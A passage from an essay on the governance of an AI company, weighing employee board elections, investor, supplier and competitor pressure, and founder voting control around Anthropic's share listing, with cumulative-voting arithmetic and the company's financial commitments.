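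The electorate matters as well. Imagine a lab with 5,000 employees, 300 of whom work on safety, and three staff seats on the board. If everyone votes for three candidates and the top three win, the sales and product departments can take every seat. Even under a system that lets voters pile all their votes on one candidate, a group needs a certain size to be sure of winning a seat:

- share of voters needed = more than 1 ÷ (number of seats + 1) = more than 25%

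The safety staff make up 6 percent, so they would need over 950 allies from other departments. Managers also decide whom to hire, which gives them some control over who votes.

Electing employee representatives can also fail to expose wrongdoing. At Volkswagen in Germany, they sat on the supervisory board throughout the years when engineers were fitting cars with software to cheat emissions tests. There is no good evidence that these representatives knew about the cheating, although many employees must have had some part in it.

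Staff control would probably help most when employees can see a danger and avoid it with little sacrifice, and least when avoiding it requires an expensive delay in a close race. A narrower vote looks more promising. Employees could elect the person who answers formal dissent, who would receive a fixed salary without shares, while the board kept control of business strategy. An election could give that person the staff's trust and the independence from the chief executive that the job requires.

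### Pressure without votes

Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though they can't outvote its founders and the company warns that its decisions may conflict with their "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the stock ended its first day at just over $97. These investors can still sell, and a falling price hurts everyone who owns the stock.

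The founders would also lose money if the share price fell. A drop of a tenth from $97 would take about $2.3 billion off each founder's 240 million shares. A founder who had kept the pledge to give away 80 percent of those shares would personally lose about $470 million. The pledge therefore weakens the founders' selfish reason to care about the price, but it gives them another reason, since a lower price would also leave less for the charities.

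The company's need for money is an even stronger pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its cash before the listing at $131 billion. Anthropic itself sold nearly all the shares on offer, so the listing raised about $91.6 billion for the company before fees, not counting a separate private sale (Anthropic, 2026). Together, the cash and proceeds cover a little over a quarter of the commitments. Paying the rest would take all of the company's revenue for more than eight years at the third quarter's rate of $16.8 billion a quarter. Anthropic therefore has to grow very quickly or raise more money, and either is harder for a company that keeps delaying its best models.

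Anthropic's suppliers also have influence, because a supplier it can't easily replace can get the chief executive's attention without a board seat. Amazon and Google own shares with almost no voting rights, but they sell Anthropic computing power, and Google competes with it. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), written before the filing, warned that investors would keep pricing in a risk unless the prospectus set out a credible plan for using several vendors after 2029.

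Competitors limit what even a well-meaning majority can do. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. The founders can use their votes to overrule an investor who demands a faster launch, but they can't stop a customer from leaving for OpenAI because the launch was late. According to the prospectus, Anthropic did limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators so that it could spend the computing power on research and safety. Those decisions show that its leaders have some room to refuse business, although the second also served the company's research.

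Shareholders sometimes ask for more caution, not less. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. Activist shareholders had raised such concerns at its annual meetings for years, and the company had pushed back. Zuckerberg's votes let him ignore them. Anthropic's Class F share would protect its founders from shareholders like these just as well as from shareholders who want faster model releases.
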